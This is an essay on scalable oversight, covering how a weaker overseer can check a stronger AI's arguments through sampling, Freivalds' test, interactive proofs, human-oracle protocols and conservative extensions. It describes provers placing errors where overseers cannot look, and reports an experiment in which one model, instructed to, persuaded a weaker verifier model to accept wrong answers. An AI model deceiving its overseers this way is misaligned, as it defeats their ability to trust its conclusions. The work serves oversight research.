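# Whether a weak overseer can verify the conclusions of a stronger AI model

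## What would it mean to verify a conclusion one could not have reached?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker party can supervise a stronger AI model. The weaker party, the overseer, may be a person or a less capable model. The stronger party, the prover, gives a conclusion and an argument for it, and the overseer has to accept or reject the conclusion. This is hard when the overseer could not have produced the argument and can check only part of it. Every argument has premises, which are claims it uses without deriving them, and one false premise can lead to a false conclusion even if every inference is correct. Much of the subject therefore concerns which premises the overseer has confirmed and which it takes on trust. Methods of checking often just replace trust in one claim with trust in another.

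Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that researchers found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One is an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10, 12 or 14 used in practice. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack requires 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, after the attacker has obtained 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages. At a billion billion encryptions a second, producing those encryptions alone would take about 1.3 million years. Nobody can run the attack, so it exists only as an analysis on paper. A cryptographer can follow its inferences and confirm some premises by calculation, but no one can test the premises about how much work each stage takes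 at full scale. Green leaves open whether the claimed gain over a 2013 attack would survive once someone worked out all the details.

The other attack, on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK, came with code that runs in a few hours against a challenge version of the scheme. Anyone can check that the code recovers keys, without having to trust the model. But the challenge version uses easier parameters than the designers proposed for real use, so the claim that the attack roughly halves the full scheme's bits of security still depends on theory.

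An overseer can accept such a conclusion without verifying it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who asks a model for a conference schedule without clashes. If the organiser accepts the schedule because the model's last ten were fine, they are trusting the system, and their grounds would be the same whatever this schedule contained. If they accept it because the model's explanation reads well, they have been persuaded. Verification begins when the organiser looks up particular speakers and rooms in fixed records, with a known chance of exposing a clash if there is one, however the model answers.

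Zhang and colleagues call the aim "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the overseer judges a claim by checking its consequences or its derivation, without seeing the model's internals. The distinction matters because a model's explanation need not describe the process that produced its answer, and a plausible explanation can do harm. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Green reports a similar problem in research, where models produce real results but are much better at producing results that only look real. Trusting a system because of its good record can be reasonable, but a record that the overseer compiled on tasks it could check is evidence about tasks of that kind, and the conclusions at issue here are of a different kind.

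### Why checking can cost less than finding

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, because the checker does not always have to retrace the steps. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives factoring as an example. Someone given two large prime factors can easily check them by multiplying, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible if they are large enough.

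A recent example is RSA-896, a challenge number 270 digits long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September 2026. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor over thirty years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Checking the factors takes one multiplication. By the school method, this requires 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products and some additions, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. The checker does not need to understand the software that did the search. The difference in effort between searching and checking grows with the size of the number. For a 2048-bit number, the multiplication takes about five times as many steps, but finding the factors is still beyond classical computers, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored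 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

A reader without a computer can check the last three digits. The two factors end in 919 and 489, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This catches some copying errors but is almost no evidence that the factors are right, because anyone could invent two 135-digit numbers with those endings. A prover who knows in advance which part the overseer will check can make that part correct.

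Factoring belongs to a large family of problems, called NP by complexity theorists, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. Many claims are outside this family. *Informed oversight*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, uses the example of a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the prover supplies a string and claims that it is the hash of some input beginning with 111. Even an overseer smarter than the prover cannot tell this from the string, but the prover can prove it by revealing the input. Now suppose the prover claims instead that the string is *not* the hash of any short input beginning with 111. A single such input would refute this claim, but nothing comparably short would establish it.

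Safety claims tend to be negative, such as that a program contains no hidden flaw or that a cipher has no practical attack. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined results that Anthropic had shared on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) records that the company found no improved attack on systems built on unstructured lattices, one major branch of the family. The group treats this, along with some supporting theory, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure, though it is not a proof. A failed search is stronger evidence the harder someone searched, so the group asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The group also relied partly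 on AI models to estimate the resources one of the new attacks would require.

### How general is the difference?

Researchers disagree sharply about how many problems are like factoring, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Much of the argument began with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, which several AI companies hope to hand over to AI models. Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation, and that this very general principle applies to alignment research too.

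*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), draws on a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and cannot understand that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks outsourcing goes roughly this way by default when the client could not have done the work. The client does not know what to ask for and cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud, since that already takes some expertise. Worst of all, the client does not notice the failure, and so never starts the trial and error that usually fixes bad work. Wentworth thinks better experts do not help much, because the bottleneck is the client's own understanding.

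In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the point to household goods. A buyer can easily confirm that a chair holds a person up, but may realize only after months of soreness, if at all, that the chair and screen together force the neck into a bad angle. Properties that are easy to verify are easy to outsource, but they seldom include everything that matters. Wentworth is also unimpressed by the appeal to NP, because it shows that checking is easier than finding only for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

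However, people hand over expert work all the time, and the results are mostly good enough. No one person could design an airliner, yet airlines buy aircraft that fly. A client who cannot program can still see that a program is slow or crashes. A review beneath Wentworth's 2023 post argues that if judging ideas were no easier than having them, open debate among experts would not work at all, and a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else of it. One reply to the everyday examples is that the client's judgment often contributes little to the result. Patients are poor judges of treatments, but other doctors are better ones, and most of what people buy is a standard product that many others have already tried.

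The two sides are partly defending different claims, as some replies to the 2024 essay point out. The record of ordinary outsourcing is good evidence that checking work is easier than producing it. It is poor evidence for the much stronger claim that checking is easy enough to catch every flaw that matters, since a buyer who misses a flaw still counts the purchase as a success. The weaker claim is enough to show that delegation can be worthwhile, but not to justify accepting a single conclusion on which a great deal depends. To dispute such a conclusion, Wentworth needs only one property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes an intermediate position, arguing that research one can test by experiment or formal methods is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and that progress on the testable part could help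 with the rest. This seems right as far as it goes, and it moves the dispute from whole fields to particular claims.

### Why a premise stays unchecked

An overseer who has followed an argument may still not have confirmed all its premises, for three reasons. The simplest is that the overseer could check any one premise but not all of them, because there are too many or each takes too long. The attack on AES is an extreme case, and a proof with ten thousand routine steps is a more usual one. More time, money or help removes this obstacle. An overseer who has none of these can check a sample of the premises, but must then decide how much confidence in the rest is justified if the sample contains no errors.

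The overseer may also be unable to derive a premise from anything it accepts. Suppose a model proves a statement about whole numbers using an axiom about very large infinite sets, and the overseer's own assumptions neither prove nor refute that axiom. The overseer can read every line of the proof, but even with unlimited time it could not derive the axiom. It can adopt the axiom or look for some other assurance that using it does no harm. Logicians sometimes provide this assurance by showing that the stronger set of axioms is a conservative extension of the weaker one, meaning that it proves nothing new about the questions the overseer can state.

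Some premises require a judgment that the overseer makes badly or cannot make. Wentworth imagines an AI that delivers a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for a particular buyer, by the buyer's own long-term values. Even if the logic is sound, the buyer cannot verify the proof, because it has to assume something about those values and the buyer does not understand them well enough to tell a correct assumption from an incorrect one. Formal work can require such judgments too. A program can check a proof line by line, but Green observes that the result is very sensitive to how someone formulated the theorem, and that it often takes a human expert to say whether the formal statement means what everybody supposes.

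A single argument can have all of these problems. A machine-written proof that an AI system is safe to deploy might have more steps than anyone could read and use axioms the reader has no reason to accept, and it would certainly contain a definition of "safe".

### Proofs and protocols

An axiom is a statement adopted without proof as a starting point. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so one can check it statement by statement. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that one can prove from them. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic a contradiction allows one to prove anything. The theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. For example, "Anna is taller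 than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" do not contradict each other, but both may be false. A correct proof therefore establishes that the conclusion is true if the axioms are, but checking the proof does not make the axioms any less doubtful.

A protocol is a set of rules for an exchange between prover and overseer that specify who may ask what and when the overseer accepts. Computer scientists give "soundness" a different meaning for protocols. A protocol is sound if, whatever the prover does, the overseer has at most a small stated probability of accepting a false conclusion. It is complete if the overseer accepts true conclusions when the prover is honest. Both properties are necessary, since a protocol would be perfectly sound if the overseer rejected everything and perfectly complete if the overseer accepted everything.

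Classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check without error. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption to model a person. In their protocol, each passed check adds evidence, and the overseer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The overseer rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out first. They call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If there is a 0.98 probability in each round that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is about 0.90 over five rounds and 0.67 over twenty, provided that the evidence can reach the threshold in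 that time.

The guarantee also depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. The mathematics doesn't provide these rates, so whoever applies the protocol has to establish them for the task at hand. The overseer then has to trust those rates instead of the model.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) discusses three of the best-known proposals for extending what a limited overseer can check. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's errors. In amplification, assisted copies of the overseer answer the easier questions that make up a hard one, then combine their answers. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help them evaluate work, and use these assisted evaluations to train more capable models.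 All three mainly reduce the effort of checking. They help less when the overseer's own judgment is in doubt, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

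## What does checking some of the premises establish?

Suppose a model gives an argument whose conclusion depends on all of its 100 premises, and each premise looks 99% likely to be true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An overseer who finds every premise convincing may therefore still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. To be 99% confident that all the premises are true, the overseer would need about 99.99% confidence in each one.

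Treating the premises as independent is itself a premise. The probability that all are true could be as high as 99% if they tend to fail together, for instance because they all depend on one dataset, or as low as zero if their failures never coincide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists the problem among its open questions. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an AISI research agenda, describes how an overseer could become overconfident because an AI offers many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. It also notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time, so a second reader may well repeat the first one's mistake.

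### Checking a sample

Suppose an argument has 100 premises, and the overseer can settle any premise it checks but has time for only 20. If exactly one premise is false, checking 20 at random finds it 20% of the time. Finding no false premise in the sample is therefore weak evidence that all 100 are true. An overseer that initially thought one false premise and none were equally likely would still put the probability of a false premise at 44%.

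Checking a random sample of premises gives much stronger evidence for a conclusion that would still hold if a few of them were false. Suppose an argument has 100 premises, and at least ten must be false to overturn its conclusion. If ten are false, 20 random draws will find at least one of them about 88% of the time, even if the same premise can be drawn twice. An overseer who initially considered ten false premises and none equally likely, and then found none in the sample, would put the probability of ten at about 11%.

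If a share ε of the premises is false, q random draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − ε)^q. This probability does not depend on the total number of premises, so twenty draws are as likely to detect an error when 10% of 10,000 premises are false as when 10% of 100 are. This makes sampling attractive for very long arguments.

An argument is robust if its conclusion still holds when a small share of its premises are false, and fragile if one false premise is enough to defeat it. An estimate averaged over hundreds of measurements can be robust, while a mathematical proof is usually fragile because later lines build on earlier ones. Sampling gives useful assurance about robust arguments but very little about fragile ones, so the overseer needs to know which kind it is checking. If it accepts the prover's claim that ten premises would have to be false to defeat the argument, it is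 trusting a claim it cannot test by sampling the 100 premises.

### Errors that no check can reach

So far the overseer could check any premise, but only a few of them. Many overseers cannot judge some premises at all. A doctor reviewing a model's treatment plan, for example, might be able to confirm everything it states about the patient but nothing about the statistical method behind the dose. Suppose an overseer can judge 60 of the 100 premises and checks all 60. If the one false premise is among the other 40, the overseer has no chance of finding it, even with more time.

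Checking 60 of an argument's 100 premises can give a weaker guarantee than checking 20. If the overseer checks 20 chosen at random from the whole list, it has a 20% chance of finding a single error wherever it is, because the prover cannot predict which premises will be checked. But if the overseer checks only the 60 it is able to judge, a prover that knows which those are can put the error among the other 40. This may happen without any intent to deceive, because when people train a model by correcting the mistakes they notice, the mistakes that remain tend to be ones they cannot notice.

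A conclusion's robustness to false premises helps only if the overseer can check enough of the premises. Suppose at least ten premises would have to be false for the conclusion to be wrong. If the overseer can check all but eight, a wrong conclusion would mean at least two false premises among those it can check, and checking them all would find these. If it can't check 40, all ten false premises could be among the 40, so this reasoning gives no assurance.

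### A test that makes small errors visible

For some fragile claims, there are much better methods than sampling. The standard example is a test for matrix products that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications by the school method. Suppose the prover claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random vector, a list of n zeros and ones. It multiplies the vector by B and the result by A, then separately multiplies the original vector by C. If the two answers differ, the claim is false.

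For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims 51 in place of 50. If the verifier picks the vector (0, 1), multiplying it by B gives (6, 8), and multiplying that by A gives (22, 50). Multiplying the original vector by the prover's table gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. The vector (1, 1) also exposes it, since the two results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). The other two possible vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 0), give the second column no weight, so the check doesn't detect the error.

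Each round has at least a one-half chance of detecting an error, whatever the size of the tables. If C is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry. One position in the random vector multiplies that entry. If the rest of the vector is fixed, that position can still be 0 or 1, and at most one of those values gives the correct result for the row. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error with probability below one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product.

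A single wrong entry makes a claimed matrix product false, even if it has a million entries. A verifier who recalculated 20 entries at random would find that error one time in 50,000. Freivalds' test is more likely to catch it because each round combines all the entries into a short list of numbers, where an error in any entry is likely to show up. The verifier must trust its own arithmetic and random choices, but need not assume anything about the prover.

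### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the verifier can also ask questions that depend on earlier answers. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has only a feasible amount and can make random choices. The protocol must be complete and sound, as defined in the previous section.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such conversations, called interactive proofs, can verify the answers to exactly those problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes (IP = PSPACE). These problems include deciding whether the first player can force a win in many kinds of board game with a limited number of moves. Solving such a problem directly may require checking an enormous number of possible games, but a verifier can become almost certain of the answer after a short exchange.

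The method expresses the problem as a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and turns it into a polynomial, an expression made only of sums and products. For example, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Unlike the original formula, the polynomial can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. This helps the verifier tell polynomials apart, because two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a large enough set, two different polynomials will almost certainly have different values there.

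The protocol deals with one variable at a time. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable that summarises what happens over all values of the others. The verifier checks that it fits the original claim, picks a random number for that variable and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial, and will then almost certainly have to justify a wrong value. After the last round, the verifier evaluates the formula once, with the random numbers in place of the variables, and compares the result with the prover's claimed value.

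In that last step the verifier has to evaluate the formula itself, so the whole computation has to exist as a formula.

### When the computation asks a person

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an example where no such formula exists. A model writes a long legal contract, and someone has to confirm that every passage is correct by human judgment. The computation asks a person about each passage and accepts if every answer is yes. Researchers model the person's judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can open or rewrite as a formula. A person can judge any passage in the contract, but the algebra would need a verdict at a random point between passages, where there is no text to judge.

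A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party can consult such a black box. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 proof that it fails with probability 1 when the black box's answers are random. Chen and colleagues report that AISI's alignment researchers think a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgment, so it does not apply to a matrix product, which has an exact definition.

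Barbara and colleagues proved that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults a random oracle. For any number of steps t, there is a computation of that length for which the verifier must query the oracle a number of times proportional to t, so the verifier saves at most a constant factor compared with running the whole computation.

The proof uses a claim that depends on every answer, such as "an odd number of these 1,000 answers are yes". Suppose an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim like this 99% of the time, and the verifier asks the oracle only 100 of the questions. Changing one of the 1,000 answers at random makes the claim false, but a cheating prover can still send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can notice only if it asks the question whose answer changed, which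 happens at most 10% of the time. It therefore accepts the false claim at least 89% of the time. More rounds of conversation do not help. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power does not help either, because cheating takes little more work than being honest.

Claims that depend on every answer are common, though claims about odd numbers are artificial. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a claim that some molecule passes every test in a series, where one failed test rules out a candidate. The claim that every passage of a contract is correct has the same form.

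The theorem covers random oracles, which have no pattern for a protocol to exploit. Human judgments do have patterns, since someone who approves one passage will probably approve a nearly identical one. The theorem rules out a general method that assumes nothing about the person or the computation. Any method that works has to assume something about one or the other, and the overseer has to trust that assumption.

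### What a protocol can assume instead

Chen and colleagues found two assumptions under which a single prover is enough. One is that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
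2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list matching the fingerprint, and that the computation accepts when it uses the answers on that list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if the cryptographic proof is valid and all the answers match.

Robustness guarantees that the result is right if no more than a share ε of the answers on the list are wrong. If more are wrong, a sample of 2/ε answers misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. Chen and colleagues state an overall error bound of one half, allowing for the cryptography, and the verifier can reduce it by repeating the protocol. With ε at 1%, the verifier asks the person 200 questions per run, whether the full computation would have required 10,000 or ten million.

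They also give protocols that are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. These are more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because one wrong answer can change which questions should follow. The prover then has to commit to each level of questions in advance, and the protocol needs more resources as the number of levels, d, grows.

| What the protocol assumes about the task | Computing power of a cheating prover | Questions to the oracle |
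|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions that do not depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | About 1/ε |
| Robust, with d levels of dependent questions | Unlimited | About d/ε |
| Robust, with or without dependent questions | Limited | 2/ε |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Limited | 1 |

The counts for a prover with unlimited power leave out logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with the confidence the verifier wants.

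Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust in this sense. They argue that human judgment is error-prone anyway, so a result that a few different answers would change means little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. However, their contract example shows that this may not be enough. If one person judges each of 1,000 passages, one wrong answer in 1,000 can change the result. If three people judge each passage, two wrong answers in 3,000 can change it, which is a smaller share. With more readers the share approaches one in 2,000, and the verifier would then need about 4,000 questions to check a claim about 1,000 passages. Majority voting reduces occasional human mistakes, but it does not let the verifier check a fragile claim with a small sample. A weaker claim, such as that at least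 95% of the passages are correct, could be robust if the true figure were well away from 95%.

The other assumption is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover can then commit to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks with a single query to the oracle that the two fit together there. This works because, as in Shamir's protocol, different polynomials almost never agree at a random point. Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, since a standard construction extends any database to a polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to calculate it. No one knows how to extend a person's judgment to a polynomial.

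The protocols for provers with limited computing power also depend on cryptography. A prover that could find two lists with the same fingerprint could change its answers after seeing which ones the verifier had picked. It is normally safe to assume that a prover can't do this, but the assumption is less safe when the prover is a model of the kind that found the attack on HAWK.

Chiesa and colleagues propose a third way round the theorem, in which the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. The prover can then show that every answer in its computation is genuine, even if the task is not robust. The overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. This saves the overseer effort, but the person who acts as the oracle still has to answer every question that comes up in the computation and sign each answer. A debate between two models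 can also get round the theorem if one of them is honest, as a later section explains.

A more basic limitation of all these protocols is that the verifier must have a description of the computation, even if it is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list the case where the verifier has no such description as an open problem. An overseer that could not have produced an argument will often lack this description, because it does not know which questions a correct method would involve. It can still confirm that the prover followed a stated procedure, but it has to trust that the procedure answers the original question.

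### When the checker makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues assume that the verifier never makes mistakes, but the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, allows for them. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person performs correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake, so the probability that it passes is at most 1 − c(1 − q). For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.55.

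The protocol measures the evidence with a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the bound just given, and a failed check reduces it to zero. With a bound of 0.55, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.8. If the claim is false, the score cannot rise on average, because the chance of failing cancels out the gain from passing. Since the score also never becomes negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an overseer who accepts only at 20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. This holds however the prover adapts its answers, even if the rounds are not independent.

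A fragile claim can require a very large number of checks. If the conference schedule in Zhang and colleagues' example has 100 requirements, a random check finds a single clash only 1% of the time. A person who performs each check correctly with probability 0.9 needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, but the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives that many checks is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. Even a person who never made a mistake would need 299 random checks, although they could settle the matter by going through all 100 requirements once.

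Other tasks allow a wider range in the number of checks. In one of their examples, a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass 20% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any number of checks from two to eleven meets both targets. A single check accepts too many false claims, and with twelve or more, the accumulated risk of a mistake causes too many true claims to be rejected.

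Dividing a check into smaller ones can help, even when each small check is less powerful. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two matrices in full with one who spends the same effort on five rounds of Freivalds' test. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Full multiplication would expose any error if done correctly, but they assume the person is about 94% reliable, so the chance of accepting a false claim could be as high as 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' test lower that limit to 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. These reliabilities come from a model of mental effort with invented parameters, and full multiplication also meets both targets if its assumed mental load is halved.

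In practice, c would be hard to establish. It has to hold for every answer the prover might give, including accurate answers presented in a way that makes them harder to check. An average success rate from earlier reviews is not enough, because the prover in those reviews may not have been trying to confuse anyone. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

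### Simulations with models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a weaker language model plays the verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives a set of claims in support. The verifier can accept this response, reject it, or challenge its weakest part, and the prover may then defend its answer or change it. The researchers count how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many disciplines, from which the researchers used 513.

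| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
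| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the verifier's acceptance was a useful sign that the answer was correct for two of the three pairs. When Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer, that answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the final answers in the remaining runs. The Gemini prover made only eight mistakes, too few to draw a conclusion about its verifier.

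In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. This rose to 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% at which Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes. This doesn't show that deception is easier to catch, because the deceptive runs covered every question, including easy ones where Haiku may have known the answer, while honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions. The test also covered only two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might do much better.

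The result was very different on Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. Only 24 of the 158 answers it accepted unchanged were correct. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but the verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. None of these verifiers used the prescribed checks or the scoring rule, so the results do not test the theorems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims, and challenged only those it partly understood. If so, Haiku was like the overseer who can judge 60 premises out of 100, and a longer conversation would not have helped much.

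## When is it safe to rely on axioms the overseer does not accept?

More checking does not help an overseer that doubts an axiom and could never derive it. Mathematicians met this problem in the early twentieth century, when many proofs about ordinary numbers relied on infinite sets. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of this reasoning, and Gottlob Frege's attempt to base mathematics on a general theory of properties had led to a contradiction. David Hilbert wanted to keep using infinite sets in proofs, because they were powerful, without requiring anyone to believe in them. His plan of the 1920s, Hilbert's programme, was the first detailed proposal for reaching conclusions one understands by methods one does not believe in.

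Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert’s Program*, divides the plan into three steps.

1. Identify the finitary part of mathematics, which deals only with finite objects and needs no defence. It includes calculations with particular whole numbers, and general rules such as 1 + n = n + 1, which give a correct equation whenever someone puts a number in place of n.
2. Write the rest of mathematics as a formal system, in which every statement is a string of symbols and every proof is a finite list of such strings.
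3. Prove, by finitary reasoning alone, that no proof in this system ends in a contradiction.

The third step looks feasible because a proof is a finite object even when it is about infinite ones. Sider's *Hilbert* gives a small example for the logic of "not" and "if". An assignment makes each basic sentence true or false, and fixed rules then give a value to every longer sentence. Each axiom is true under every assignment, and the only rule of inference derives only true sentences from true ones. A contradiction is always false, so no proof can end in one. Hilbert hoped to find similar arguments for arithmetic, calculus and set theory.

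The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained at the time that showing axioms to be consistent was a poor substitute for showing them to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert later separated "real" statements, which one can verify by finite calculation, from "ideal" ones, which only help in proofs. He no longer needed the ideal statements to be true, as long as every real statement they helped to prove was true.

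### Conservative extensions

Hilbert's later aim corresponds to what logicians now call conservativeness. Schoisswohl and Kovács (2021), in *Automating Induction by Reflection*, give the standard definition, in which a theory T is a conservative extension of a theory S if T can express everything S can and both prove the same statements in the language of S. T may also have new vocabulary and prove many things with it.

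Often this holds only for some statements. T is conservative over S *for a class of statements* if S proves every statement in the class that T proves. Two classes matter most here:

- **Π₁ claims** have the form "no number has property P", where a finite calculation settles whether any given number has P. An example is the claim that a certain program never prints an error message, since one can number all the possible inputs and running times and check each combination.
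- **Π₂ claims** have the form "for every number x there is a number y such that P holds of x and y", where P is again something one can calculate. The claim that a program eventually finishes on every input is of this kind.

Suppose an overseer accepts the axioms of a theory S, and a model proves a conclusion in a theory T that has extra axioms. If T is conservative over S for a class of statements that includes the conclusion, then S also proves the conclusion, so the overseer can accept it without accepting the extra axioms. This follows from the definition of conservativity, and none of the logicians cited here presents it as a claim about AI. The conclusion and the proof must both be fully formal, so this method covers a claim about a program but not a doctor's treatment plan.

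### Why consistency can be enough

Hilbert's third step would have given him conservativeness for Π₁ claims. Let S be a theory that includes elementary arithmetic, and let T be one that can reproduce any finite calculation. Suppose S proves that T is consistent, and T proves that no number has P. Then S also proves that no number has P:

1. The proof in T is a finite list of strings, and S can verify it by calculation. S therefore proves the statement "T proves that no number has P".
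2. Now reason within S, and suppose that some number n does have P. A finite calculation would confirm this. T can reproduce the calculation, so T would prove that n has P.
3. T would then prove both that n has P and that no number has P, which is a contradiction.
4. But S proves that T is consistent, so no such n exists. S has now proved that no number has P.

The argument does not require the axioms of T to be true. This is useful to an overseer because many negative safety claims are Π₁.

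The argument fails for claims that something exists. A consistent theory can prove that some number has P when none does, and no calculation would expose the mistake, because the overseer would have to check every number. For Π₂ claims, the overseer needs to know that T is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever T proves that some number has a calculable property, such a number exists.

### Where Hilbert's plan fails

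Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, has basic rules for addition and multiplication together with induction. Induction is the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is much stronger and includes axioms about infinite sets.

ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof constructs the set of all whole numbers and shows that every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true there. Inference preserves truth, so every theorem is also true there, and 0 = 1 cannot be a theorem because it is false. Consistency is a Π₁ claim because it means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this claim if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the next section covers. ZFC is therefore not conservative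 over Peano arithmetic, even for Π₁ claims.

The same theorem rules out Hilbert's original plan if, as is usually accepted, Peano arithmetic can reproduce all finitary reasoning. Finitary reasoning then cannot prove that even Peano arithmetic is consistent.

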